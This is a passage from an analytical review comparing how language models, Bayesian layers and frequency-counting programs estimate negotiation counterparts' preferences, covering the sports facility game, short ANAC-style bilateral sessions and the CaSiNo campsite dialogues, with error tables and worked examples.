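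That is slightly lower than the 189 of the estimator that used only offers. Guessing 10 points for every option of every party would also have scored 189. The structured layer improves on this constant guess by 15%, and the direct estimates improve on it by 13%. In points, the typical error falls from 13.7 to 12.6 for the structured layer and 12.8 for the direct estimates. The average option is worth only about 10 points, so neither method recovered the numbers well.

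The two methods' results differ much more by counterpart than they do overall. The third row is the average for the union, the cities and the mayor, calculated by removing the other counterparts from the overall figures.

| Counterpart | Constant guess | Structured layer | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Tourism | 115 | 99 | 96 |
| Environmental League | 264 | 201 | 129 |
| Union, cities and mayor (average) | 185 | 165 | 197 |
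| All five | 187 | 159 | 163 |

The methods are practically tied on the department. The direct estimates are far better on the League, where they halve the error of the constant guess. On the union, the cities and the mayor together, the direct estimates are worse than the constant guess, while the structured layer is somewhat better than it. The overall averages are close because the direct estimates' large advantage on the League offsets their smaller losses elsewhere. Without the League, the structured layer would be ahead by roughly 150 to 170.

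Konishi and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as more balanced across parties. There is little support for this in the raw errors, whose standard deviation across the five parties is about 45 for the structured layer and 49 for the direct estimates. There is some support when the errors are compared with those of the constant guess. The structured layer's error is 14% lower for the department, 24% lower for the League and, on average, 11% lower for the other three parties, while the direct estimates' error is 16% lower, 51% lower and 6% higher, respectively. However, the average over three parties may hide large differences among them.

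Konishi and colleagues report no uncertainty for any of these errors. Repeating the negotiation many times would reduce the noise from differences between conversations, but every run uses the same score tables, so the comparison covers only five preference profiles. A four-point difference in the average could easily reverse with five others. Results also don't carry over reliably from one game in this family to another. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the original experiments on other models and found that the models' relative performance depended on the game.

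### Why the structured layer did badly on the League

The League puts all of its weight on two issues, 55% on ecology and 45% on infrastructure. No hypothesis on the estimator's list matches this, because each one gives the two top-ranked issues a combined 60% and the other 40% to issues that the League doesn't care about.

The estimator also approaches this upper limit of 33% slowly. Before any evidence, its average estimate of the weight on ecology is 20%. Under Luce's rule, one remark from the League singling out ecology raises the estimate to 24%, two raise it to 27%, and four raise it to 30%.

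Finding the hypothesis closest to each party's true scores gives an estimate of how much of the League's error comes from the restricted list. An estimator that always returned that hypothesis would have an MSE of about 92 for the League, 84 for the cities, 35 for the union, 19 for the department and 17 for the mayor. Averaging over several hypotheses could reduce the error slightly. The League's concentrated scores therefore make it the hardest of the five for this estimator, as expected.

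They don't account for the whole error, though, because 92 is less than half of 201. If the explanation is right, the structured layer should also have done badly on the cities, which put 60% of their weight on compensation and fit the list almost as badly as the League. It may have, because an error of 200 for the cities would leave a plausible average of about 147 for the union and the mayor. All of this is inference from the score tables, and Konishi and colleagues did not test it.

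The way the League speaks may have added to the error. A deal must include an option for every issue, so a party has to name options even where it has no preference. Abdelnabi and colleagues print a transcript in which an environmental agent notes privately that employment, funding and compensation are not its concern, then proposes a specific option for each. According to the extraction prompt for GPT-4.1, agents probably prefer what they propose but may be compromising. The list of signals also has no stance for indifference. The closest is "oppose", which the prompt also applies to issues that a speaker plays down.

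A direct estimate has none of these restrictions. GPT-4.1 can write zeros for three issues, and it has good reason to do so from the outset, since anyone would expect an environmental group to care about the environment. The prompts also help, because in the original game SportCo learns from its instructions that the environmental party will score the strongest ecological option highest and that the cities want more compensation.

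Before the negotiation began, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each agent to guess every party's preferred option on each issue from its own instructions alone. GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 42%, compared with about 27% for random guessing. GPT-4 also often recognised that a party would be neutral on an issue. Konishi and colleagues don't report what GPT-4.1 would have estimated before reading the messages, so some of its success on the League may not have come from the negotiation.

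GPT-4.1's estimate was still far off, with an MSE of 129. A guess that the League splits its 100 points equally between ecology and infrastructure, values the middle options at half the top ones, and cares about nothing else would have had an MSE of 3. GPT-4.1 probably spread many points over the other three issues or got the scale of the scores wrong.

### From estimates to agreements

The agreement rates are more reliable than the errors. With 500 runs, each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gap between 62% and 32% is far too large to be chance. The gap between 32% with direct estimates and 37% with no estimates could well be chance, so it is unclear whether direct estimates harmed the agents, though they did not help.

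It is not entirely clear what counts as an agreement. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original paper requires a deal to exceed each party's minimum, while its code also accepts a deal that exactly equals it. Three deals in the harder game satisfy everyone under the code's rule. The paper's rule would leave only one, because one of the three gives the cities exactly their minimum of 50 points and another gives the mayor exactly the minimum of 55. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the scoring script lowers SportCo's minimum by 10 points, which would raise the number of agreements from three to 12. Konishi and colleagues built on this code, and they report that 0.4% of all deals are possible agreements, which matches a count of three. If the script's lower minimum nevertheless applied in their runs, all of the agreement rates would be too high, but the ranking of the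 methods would probably stay the same.

Two sets of estimates with nearly the same error can lead to such different results partly because the MSE counts all 19 options equally, while success depends on whether SportCo's final deal is one of three. Suppose one estimate of the League's scores is 20 points too low for each of the League's two favourite options, and another is 20 points too low for each of the two middle options. Both have an MSE of 42. The first still gives the correct total of 47 points for the middle options, just above the League's minimum of 45. The second gives a total of 7, so an agent that relied on it would never expect the League to accept any of the three deals.

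The structured layer may also have been wrong in a way that helped the agents agree. All three acceptable deals take the middle option on infrastructure, ecology and compensation. Before any evidence, the average of the estimator's shapes makes the middle option best for every party, whether there are three options or five. An agent looking for a deal that the others would like would therefore start close to the acceptable deals, even if its scores for each party were poor. This too is an inference. One test would be to give the agents the estimator's starting values, without updating, and measure how often they agree. Another would be to change the scores so that the only acceptable deals lie at the ends of the ranges.

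Even without supplied estimates, the original prompts instruct each agent to infer the others' preferences in a private scratchpad before making a proposal. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed this instruction, GPT-4's rate of full agreement fell from 33% to 15%, and its rate of agreement among at least five parties fell from 81% to 60%, over 20 runs each. If the agents of Konishi and colleagues kept the instruction, asking GPT-4.1 for numbers would mostly have repeated a step it was already taking. The structured layer would have added a record that GPT-4.1 could not easily produce itself, covering everything each party had said and offered, including messages that had dropped out of the model's six-message window.

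An accurate estimate may not help an agent that doesn't know how to use it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found this in a related game with five parties, one of which secretly wants the talks to fail. The agents play a series of negotiations and rate how far they trust the others after each one. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not significantly improve their results unless their instructions explained how to use the ratings. With such guidance, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Trust is simpler to estimate than a table of 19 scores, so agents might need even more guidance to use the scores.

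The same experiments show that when the parties vote on deals themselves, instead of leaving a script to check their minimums, a high agreement rate can include many invalid deals, in which a party accepts less than its own minimum. In the baseline games of Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini without step-by-step reasoning reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but the rate of invalid agreements was 67.8%. With reasoning, it agreed 95.5% of the time and the invalid rate fell to 14.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also with reasoning, agreed 94.5% of the time with almost no invalid deals. The 37% that GPT-4.1 reached without any estimates therefore doesn't show how much a structured layer could improve current models' results, though the newer game is also easier in one respect, because a deal needs only four votes out of five.

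## Two-party negotiations seen only through their offers

In the sports facility game, the estimator that used only offers had a mean squared error of 189, no better than a constant guess. But Konishi and colleagues had given each offer very little weight, so this result is only weak evidence of how much can be inferred from offers. Kuru and colleagues provide a better test. They gave eight language models lists of offers with the time of each, but no conversation, and compared the models' direct estimates with those of two simple counting programs.

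They conclude that the language models generally outperform the counting programs, but averages computed from their tables support this only in part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest error in estimating the utilities of deals, with an RMSE of about 0.17, compared with 0.20 and 0.24 for the two counting programs. But the simpler counting program is the best of all ten estimators at ranking deals, with an average Spearman correlation of about 0.78.

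### Sixty short negotiations

The test uses five negotiation domains, each with two opposing preference profiles. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and opposition is the average gap between the two sides' utilities for the same deal.

| Domain | Issues and options | Possible deals | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 issues with 4, 4, 5 and 3 options | 240 | 0.22 |
| Holiday | 4 issues with 4 options each | 256 | 0.28 |
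| Fruit | 4 issues with 5 options each | 625 | 0.28 |
| Energy | 4 issues with 5 options each | 625 | 0.31 |
| Island | 8 issues with 2 options each | 256 | 0.56 |

Car and Energy come from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between negotiating programs. The other three come from experiments in which people negotiated with programs.

Kuru and colleagues simulated the negotiators with four programs that concede in roughly the way people do. ConcederAgent opens with its best deal and concedes gradually. ParsCatAgent also concedes over time, but switches between several patterns of concession and picks its offers with some randomness. ParsAgent adds similar randomness and uses its own count of the other side's offers to look for deals that both sides might accept. HybridAgent, designed for negotiating with people, combines a concession schedule with reactions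 to what the other side does.

Each of the six possible pairs of the four programs negotiated twice in each of the five domains, swapping profiles the second time, for a total of 60 sessions. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the swap and gives 30.) Sessions had a limit of 20 rounds, because people rarely exchange more than about ten offers. The programs reached no deal in 23 sessions and took 10.4 rounds on average in the other 37.

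Every session provides two estimation tasks, one for each side's preferences, so there are 120 tasks, or 24 per domain. The tasks cover only ten sets of hidden scores because each domain has two profiles.

The sessions ran on a platform that Doğru, Keskin and colleagues (2024) describe in *NegoLog*, which passes the offers to any number of estimators while the negotiators follow their own strategies. All ten estimators therefore received the same offers, and none could affect the bidding. This avoids the problem with judging an estimator by the deals its agent reaches.

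### What the language models were asked and told

The prompt contains the counterpart's offers so far, the time remaining at each offer, and the names of all issues and options. The model must return issue weights that add up to 1 and a value between 0 and 1 for every option. This requires 20 numbers in the Car and Holiday domains and 24 in the others.

The prompt also includes a schema, a template that names every number the model must supply. A program checks the answer against the schema and rejects it if an issue or option is missing or has the wrong format. The check makes the answers usable but doesn't improve their accuracy.

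None of the models had special training for the task, but the prompt includes notes on how to interpret the offers. According to these notes, early offers show what the counterpart really wants, later ones show concessions, and the timing of changes reveals its strategy. The notes also include the rule that the more often the counterpart changes its offer on an issue, the less that issue matters to it.

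The counting programs are built on largely the same assumptions. The test therefore shows how well a model applies stated rules to a short record, but gives little evidence of whether it would have worked out those rules itself. Kuru and colleagues treat the task as a test of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. Running the same prompt without the notes would test that better.

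The models could also use the meanings of the option names, which the counters could not. The paper's sample schema for a holiday lists a caravan, a hostel and a hotel as accommodation, and a model might predict that most people prefer the hotel even without any offers. Kuru and colleagues do not report estimates made without offers, so it is unknown how much the names contributed.

### Estimating preferences by counting

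The simpler counter comes from HardHeaded, a negotiating agent by van Krimpen and colleagues. It keeps a running score for each issue. Whenever the counterpart makes two offers in a row with the same option on an issue, that issue's score goes up:

new issue score = old issue score + (1 − t)

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, so an unchanged option counts for more early in the session. Dividing each issue's score by the sum of all the scores gives the estimated weights. For the options, the counter only needs to know how often each one has appeared:

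value of an option = (times it appeared) ÷ (times the issue's most frequent option appeared)

The example party scores issue A at 60, 30 and 0, and issue B at 40, 10 and 0. Suppose it makes five offers. Both issues start with a score of 0.5.

| Time | Offer | True value to the party | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1B1 | 100 | – | – |
| 0.2 | A1B1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | A1B2 | 70 | 0.6 | 0 |
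| 0.6 | A1B3 | 60 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | A2B2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

After five offers, the issue scores are 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B. This gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36, close to the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

The option values are much worse. A1 appeared four times, A2 once and A3 never, so their values are 1, 0.25 and 0. On issue B, the first two options each appeared twice and the third once, for values of 1, 1 and 0.5. On the party's 100-point scale, the estimated scores are 64, 16 and 0 for issue A and 36, 36 and 18 for issue B. The counter scores the party's concessions on B as if they were preferences.

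Across the nine possible deals, this estimate has an RMSE of 18 points, or 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its Spearman correlation is 0.90. It ranks the deals mostly correctly because its weights are nearly right and the party's favourite options appeared at least as often as any others.

Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, describe several ways this counter goes wrong. If a stubborn counterpart keeps repeating one offer, every issue's score rises by the same amount each time, so the estimated weights drift towards equality. A counterpart that offers deals at random from within an acceptable range will change its offers on important issues too, even when it is not conceding. Late in a negotiation, a counterpart may also concede on an important issue and make up for the loss on several minor ones.

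Their alternative, which Kuru and colleagues call Scientist, compares blocks of offers instead of consecutive pairs. A statistical test checks whether the mix of options on each issue has changed from one block to the next. If the counterpart seems to have conceded on at least one issue, the issues whose mix stayed the same gain weight. The counter also adds 1 to every option's count and raises the results to a power γ:

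value of an option = [(1 + times it appeared) ÷ (1 + times the most frequent option appeared)]^γ

Tunalı and colleagues set γ to 0.25, so that an option does not fall far behind simply because the counterpart keeps repeating another. In 3,200 negotiations across eight domains, the average correlation between estimated and true utilities was 0.88 for this windowed counter and 0.78 for the simple one. The average Spearman correlations for the order of the issue weights were 0.71 and 0.43, respectively.

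The two papers print different rules for how quickly the windowed counter's updates shrink during a session. In the original, the amount added to an issue's score is α(1 − t^β), with α = 10 and β = 5. Kuru and colleagues print α(1 − t)^β. Halfway through a session (t = 0.5), the original rule would add 9.7, while the second rule would add 0.3 with the same settings. If Kuru and colleagues ran the rule as printed, with a similar β, their windowed counter learned almost nothing about the issue weights in the second half of a session.

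### Accuracy by domain

The first table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings of deals, measured at the end of each session. The last column is the unweighted average over the five domains.

| Estimator | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counter | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
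| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Windowed counter | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
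| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The simple counter leads o4-mini only slightly, and on Kendall's correlation the two are nearly tied, at 0.594 and 0.590. The lead comes entirely from the Island domain. Across the other four domains, o4-mini has the highest average, 0.77, and the simple counter averages about 0.75.

Even so, this table shows little evidence of a general advantage for language models. In 40 comparisons with the simple counter (eight models in five domains), the model has the higher correlation in 13 and the lower in 24, with three ties. The best model beats both counters in Car and Holiday and matches the better counter in Fruit and Energy, but it is not the same model each time, so someone choosing one estimator in advance could not count on picking the best one.

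The errors in the utilities themselves are more favourable to the models:

| Estimator | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Windowed counter | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
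| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Simple counter | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Five of the eight models have a lower average error than the simple counter, and three have a lower average error than the windowed counter. Kuru and colleagues write that both counters have higher errors in most domains, but the windowed counter has the lowest error of all in Energy and a lower error than six of the eight models in Holiday.

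The simple counter's error probably comes partly from giving a value of 0 to every option that doesn't appear in the offers. With five options per issue and only 10 or 20 offers, a counterpart may never propose some options that it likes moderately well. A language model can give such options a middling value, which reduces the error even if the model can't rank them.

Kuru and colleagues do not report how accurate an uninformed guess would be, but an invented profile suggests that many of these errors are large. If four issues have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each has five options valued at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every deal gives an RMSE of 0.19. If the profiles in Energy are anything like this, the windowed counter is the only estimator there whose utilities are more accurate than a constant. The estimated rankings are still informative, with Spearman correlations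 from 0.56 to 0.76. The estimates would therefore help someone judge which deals the counterpart prefers, but for judging by how much, they could be worse than assuming that all deals are equal.

### Why counting did so well on Island

On Island, the simple counter has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and the windowed one 0.89. Grok 3 reaches 0.85, but the other seven models score between 0.58 and 0.77.

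Kuru and colleagues suggest that a few issues account for most of the utility in this domain and that the negotiators behave more predictably, so repetition alone reveals what matters to them. Having only two options per issue probably helps too. The counter's worst errors in the worked example were on the second and third options of issue B, whereas here it only has to estimate which option the counterpart prefers and how much the issue matters.

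The counts then reflect an issue's importance twice, in the issue's weight and in the values of its options. If the counterpart never gives up its preferred option, the issue's score keeps rising and the other option's value stays at 0. If it gives up that option half the time, the issue gains little weight and both options end up with the same value. Both effects widen the estimated gap between the options on important issues and narrow it on unimportant ones.

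To use the same record, a language model has to keep track of eight issues across as many as 20 offers. If it tallies them in text, it can make mistakes that a program would not. The spread of the results fits this explanation. The correlations on Island vary by 0.29 to 0.36 around the average for GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 0.05 for the simple counter, so these models must have done far worse than their averages in some sessions. Giving the models the finished counts along with the offers would show whether tallying was the difficulty, but Kuru and colleagues did not try this.

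The models learned something from the offers on Island. The two sides' utilities for the same deal differ by 0.56 on average, and the paper reports that neither side is favoured overall. Each side's utilities must therefore vary widely from deal to deal, and guessing the same utility for every deal would give an RMSE of at least 0.28, averaged over the two profiles. All eight models have lower errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest, at 0.12.

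The windowed counter has the opposite problem. It puts the deals in nearly perfect order, but its RMSE is 0.30. Its formula for option values can explain the high RMSE. With γ at 0.25, an option that never appears in 20 offers still gets a value of 0.47, so no deal on Island can have an estimated utility below 0.47. Squeezing the values upwards barely affects the order, but it makes the estimates for bad deals far too high.

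Kuru and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the correlations to find out which kinds of domain suit language models. They conclude that the models outperform the counters in balanced domains, where the two sides' utilities are equal on average, and in small unbalanced ones. But the counters have their largest lead in Island, which is perfectly balanced, and the models do best against them in Car, the least balanced of the five domains. Island also differs from the rest in its opposition and its number of issues and options, and five domains are too few to tell which of these differences explains the counters' lead there.

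All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores don't show what newer models could do with the same offers. Results from newer systems are hard to compare because those systems also work from different evidence. *GENEGO* (2026), for example, estimates a counterpart's order of preferences from the dialogue. It has a language model make pairwise comparisons and fits a statistical model to the answers.

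### Estimators built for long records

Negotiating programs can exchange hundreds or thousands of offers in a session, and most structured estimators for offers are designed for records that long. More offers don't always make counting more accurate. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita (2023) tested HardHeaded's counter on sessions of 5,000 rounds. Its estimated utilities correlated with the true ones at only 0.34, averaged over nine concession strategies.

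The counter did worst against a counterpart that concedes almost at once. After 1% of the session, this counterpart was aiming for a utility of just 0.37, so nearly all its offers contained options it did not much like. The counter treated these as the counterpart's favourites, and the correlation fell to −0.48. A short session would contain fewer such offers, and the other side would probably accept one of them early.

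Chang and Fujita's own estimator is Bayesian and uses the hypothesis space of Hindriks and Tykhonov, but drops the assumption that the counterpart concedes at a known rate. It assumes only that the counterpart tends to concede. If a new offer is worth no more to the counterpart than its previous one under a given hypothesis, that hypothesis pays no penalty. Otherwise its likelihood shrinks:

likelihood ∝ exp(−(rise in the offer's value under the hypothesis) ÷ 2σ²)

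Suppose the example party first offers A1B3 and then A3B1. With the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the value of its offers falls from 0.6 to 0.4, as expected. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the value would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If σ is 0.5, this rise multiplies the likelihood of the second set of weights by 0.30, and equal priors become posteriors of 0.77 and 0.23. The estimator does not require an assumption about how much the party should have conceded by then.

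Its correlation averaged 0.71 over the nine strategies and never fell below 0.63. The older Bayesian estimator, which does assume a rate, averaged 0.35. Against the fast conceder, the newer method scored 0.78 and the Bayesian estimator scored −0.30. The gain was mainly in reliability. A model from another agent, CUHKAgent, was more accurate than the newer method over the whole session for five of the nine strategies, but it also failed against the fast conceder, with a correlation of −0.35.

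*BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two more assumptions about behaviour. Its estimator multiplies the prior by three likelihoods. The first favours hypotheses under which the counterpart's offers become steadily less valuable to it, and the second favours those under which its early offers are among its best. The third is based on how counteroffers improve, judged by their similarity. All three use the same offers, so the estimator may count the same evidence more than once.

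Ma and colleagues tested the estimator as part of a complete negotiating agent, in 2,700 sessions of 500 steps across 45 domains. They report an RMSE of 0.134 for predicting how much the counterpart's next offer is worth to the counterpart, compared with 0.165 to 0.204 for three alternatives. This figure is not directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.17. Consecutive offers are often worth about the same, so a system can predict the next one well without accurately estimating the value of the hundreds of deals that the counterpart never proposes. The agent also achieved an average utility of 0.753, compared with 0.628 for the next best agent, but its bidding and acceptance rules may have contributed to that.

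An agent can also do well with a crude estimate of its counterpart's preferences if it uses the estimate only for coarse decisions. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that finished second in its league at ANAC in 2022, with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. The agent estimates the counterpart's preferences by counting, and the paper reports no measure of how accurate these estimates are. It uses them mainly near the deadline, against counterparts that concede late. If the best offer it has received is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the counterpart, it proposes that deal again, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to place the deal above or below 0.6.

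ChargingBoul also needs a long record to recognise a late conceder. It splits the list of offers in half, checks whether the second half contains more distinct offers than the first, and if so repeats the test on the second half. A counterpart has to pass five times in a row to count as a late conceder. The sessions of Kuru and colleagues had at most 20 offers, which is too few for a fifth pass, so the agent would never classify a counterpart as a late conceder in them.

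## Campsite dialogues and the order of three priorities

The negotiators in the previous two experiments were programs. Cui and Lin (May 2026) used conversations between people and left much less to infer. The counterpart's scores for the three items are always 5, 4 and 3, so an estimator only has to work out which score belongs to which item, with six possible orders.

Cui and Lin's system is BOND (Bayesian Opponent-belief Negotiation Distillation). Its structured layer had an average Brier score of 0.085, compared with 0.139 for equal probabilities. Direct estimates did worse than equal probabilities, except those of a model trained to imitate the structured layer. The gain did not come from updating beliefs step by step, since applying Bayes' rule to one utterance at a time also did worse than equal probabilities.

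### The campsite task

The conversations come from *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a corpus of 1,030 dialogues collected from 846 people recruited online. In each dialogue, two people play campsite neighbours who must divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. For each player, the three items are worth 5, 4 and 3 points per package, in a randomly assigned order. A player who took everything would earn 36 points, and one who walked away would earn 5. Players received a small bonus for every point, so they had a reason to care about their assigned values.

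Because the three values are known, the order determines the whole score function, with issue weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The values are close together, so swapping two neighbouring items gives a mean squared error of only 0.67 on the three scores, the same as guessing 4 for every item. Reversing the whole order gives 2.67.

The players talk about their preferences more openly than most negotiators would. Before starting, they write down a reason for wanting or not wanting each item, and they watch a video that encourages them to discuss what they need. Their early statements can still mislead. In the sample dialogue printed with the corpus, one player ranks food first, firewood second and water last, but begins by asking for firewood because the group likes big fires. The player then calls water "a little important" before offering all of it in exchange for all the food. Their final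 deal is worth 22 points to this player and 19 to the other.

Dialogues average 11.6 utterances, or about six from each side, so an estimator has little to work with.

### Naming the order

Before BOND, the best results on this task came from Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*. They trained small text encoders to score each item from a partial dialogue. Training penalized the encoders whenever an item the counterpart valued more did not score clearly higher than one the counterpart valued less. Sorting the items by score gives the estimated order. The researchers also made extra training data from the players' written reasons and from Deal-or-No-Deal, another negotiation corpus, whose books, hats and balls they renamed as campsite goods.

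They tested the rankers after each of the counterpart's first five utterances and averaged the results, giving the most weight to the earliest. The estimate made after the first utterance, which may be only a greeting, gets a third of the weight. Cui and Lin used the same average to test two direct estimators. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step, and they trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues labelled with the true order.

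| Estimator | Exact order | Top item |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.6% | 34.0% |
| Ranker using word frequencies | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 63.0% |
| Best ranker based on BERT | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Best ranker based on RoBERTa | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Supervised Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8% | 76.2% |

Every method in the table goes directly from text to an order, without a structured layer. Training on the task clearly mattered more than size. The RoBERTa ranker has about 125 million parameters but beats the prompted 70B model by 11 points. The 70B result is less certain than the others because it covers one side of 150 dialogues, while the rankers and the supervised 8B model were tested on both sides across the whole corpus.

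The averages also understate how well the rankers could do with more evidence. After five utterances from the counterpart, the best ranker predicted the exact order 63.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 dialogues, it got 66% and a human expert, one of the paper's authors, got 75%. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because players may talk about their favourite item and never say how they rank the other two.

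Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, removed this difficulty by asking only what the dialogue had revealed so far, with "not given" as a permitted answer. On 395 dialogues from the same corpus, people got all three places right 91% of the time, and GPT-4 63%. When the researchers asked for a single ranking instead of for the top, middle and bottom items in one prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 20%. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst rows of the table above, so one weak result from a prompted model is poor evidence of what prompting can achieve.

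In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 the simpler question of which item the partner wanted most or least. Given the full dialogue and no training on the corpus, GPT-4 was right about 75% to 83% of the time. The best RoBERTa ranker named the top item 83% of the time after five utterances.

### From compatibility scores to probabilities

BOND gives a probability for each of the six orders instead of naming one. Its structured layer, which Cui and Lin call the teacher, uses Llama 3.1 8B tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At every turn, the tuned model reads the dialogue so far and scores how compatible it is with each order. The teacher draws 16 samples per turn, then scales and caps the scores so that no single score can determine the result. It then applies Bayes' rule, using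 the exponential of each score as the likelihood.

Suppose the prior is equal for all six orders and the scaled scores are 1.5 for the true order, 0.5 for the second, 0 for two others and −0.5 for the last two. The exponentials are 4.48, 1.65, 1, 1, 0.61 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum gives the true order a probability of 48% and the second 18%. The Brier score is then 0.056.

Cui and Lin then trained a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the student, on about 10,000 examples of the teacher's output. The student reads the dialogue and its own side's priorities, then writes out six probabilities, an action, the action's details and a message, without scoring the orders one by one. It wrote the probabilities in a usable format on all 1,054 test turns, which came from 150 held-out dialogues.

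| Method | Brier score | Compared with equal probabilities | Top order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (structured layer) | 0.085 | 39% lower | – |
| Student | 0.114 | 18% lower | 52% |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 | 4% lower | 19% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.139 | – | 17% |
| Direct probabilities, no supervised training | 0.163 | 17% higher | 13% |
| Direct probabilities, trained on true orders | 0.163 | 17% higher | 45% |
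| Bayes' rule, one utterance at a time | 0.176 | 27% higher | 13% |
| Vote shares from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.194 | 40% higher | – |

The student's 52% comes from a second run, in which its Brier score was 0.112. The rules look for fixed word patterns and do only slightly better than equal probabilities, which shows that simple matching can find little of the evidence.

The teacher's score is good for this task but does not indicate near certainty. An estimator that gave the true order a 35% probability on every turn and divided the rest equally among the other orders would also average 0.085. The average includes the opening turns, before anyone has mentioned a preference. On the first turn, the student scored 0.146, slightly worse than it would have scored by giving every order the same probability.

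### How much of the difference is overconfidence

The two direct estimators that scored 0.163 did poorly for different reasons. The one without supervised training rarely ranked the correct order first. The one trained on true orders did so 45% of the time, nearly three times as often as chance, but its overconfidence cancelled this advantage in its score.

A simple correction shows how much that cost. Suppose an estimator is right a share a of the time. If it always gives its favourite order a probability of a and divides the rest equally among the other five, its Brier score is

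(1 − a² − (1 − a)² ÷ 5) ÷ 6

With a = 0.453, this comes to 0.122. The supervised model could therefore have beaten both equal probabilities and the keyword rules by reporting the same fixed confidence on every turn. This would only require measuring its accuracy on other dialogues beforehand.

The formula gives 0.114 for the student, almost exactly its actual score. The student's six probabilities therefore scored little better than its top-ranked order would with a fixed probability of about one half. The supervised 8B model from the earlier comparison would score about 0.111 by the same method if it kept its 53.8% accuracy on these turns. So a direct estimator with ordinary training and a crude correction could probably match the student.

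Matching the teacher's score of 0.085 would be harder. An estimator with a fixed level of confidence would have to get the exact order right 69% of the time. The teacher may reach that score with lower accuracy by being more confident when it is right, but Cui and Lin's ablation results do not include how often its top order was correct.

The training data may explain why the student did better than the model trained on true orders. A label built from the true order always puts most of the probability on that order, even when the dialogue so far is only a greeting, so a model trained on these labels never sees an uncertain answer. The student learned from the teacher's posteriors, which are spread out when there is little evidence.

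### What five votes can measure

Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities are vote shares from five answers, not numbers the model wrote, so they can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. An order that the model would name one time in ten gets a share of 0 in 59% of such samples and at least 0.2 in the rest.

This sampling noise raises the expected Brier score by

(1 − sum of squared answer frequencies) ÷ (6 × 5)

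where the frequencies are those the model would show over endless repetitions. The increase is largest, 0.028, if the model picks all six orders equally often. Taking that much off 0.194 leaves 0.166, so even unlimited votes would not have brought this baseline below equal probabilities.

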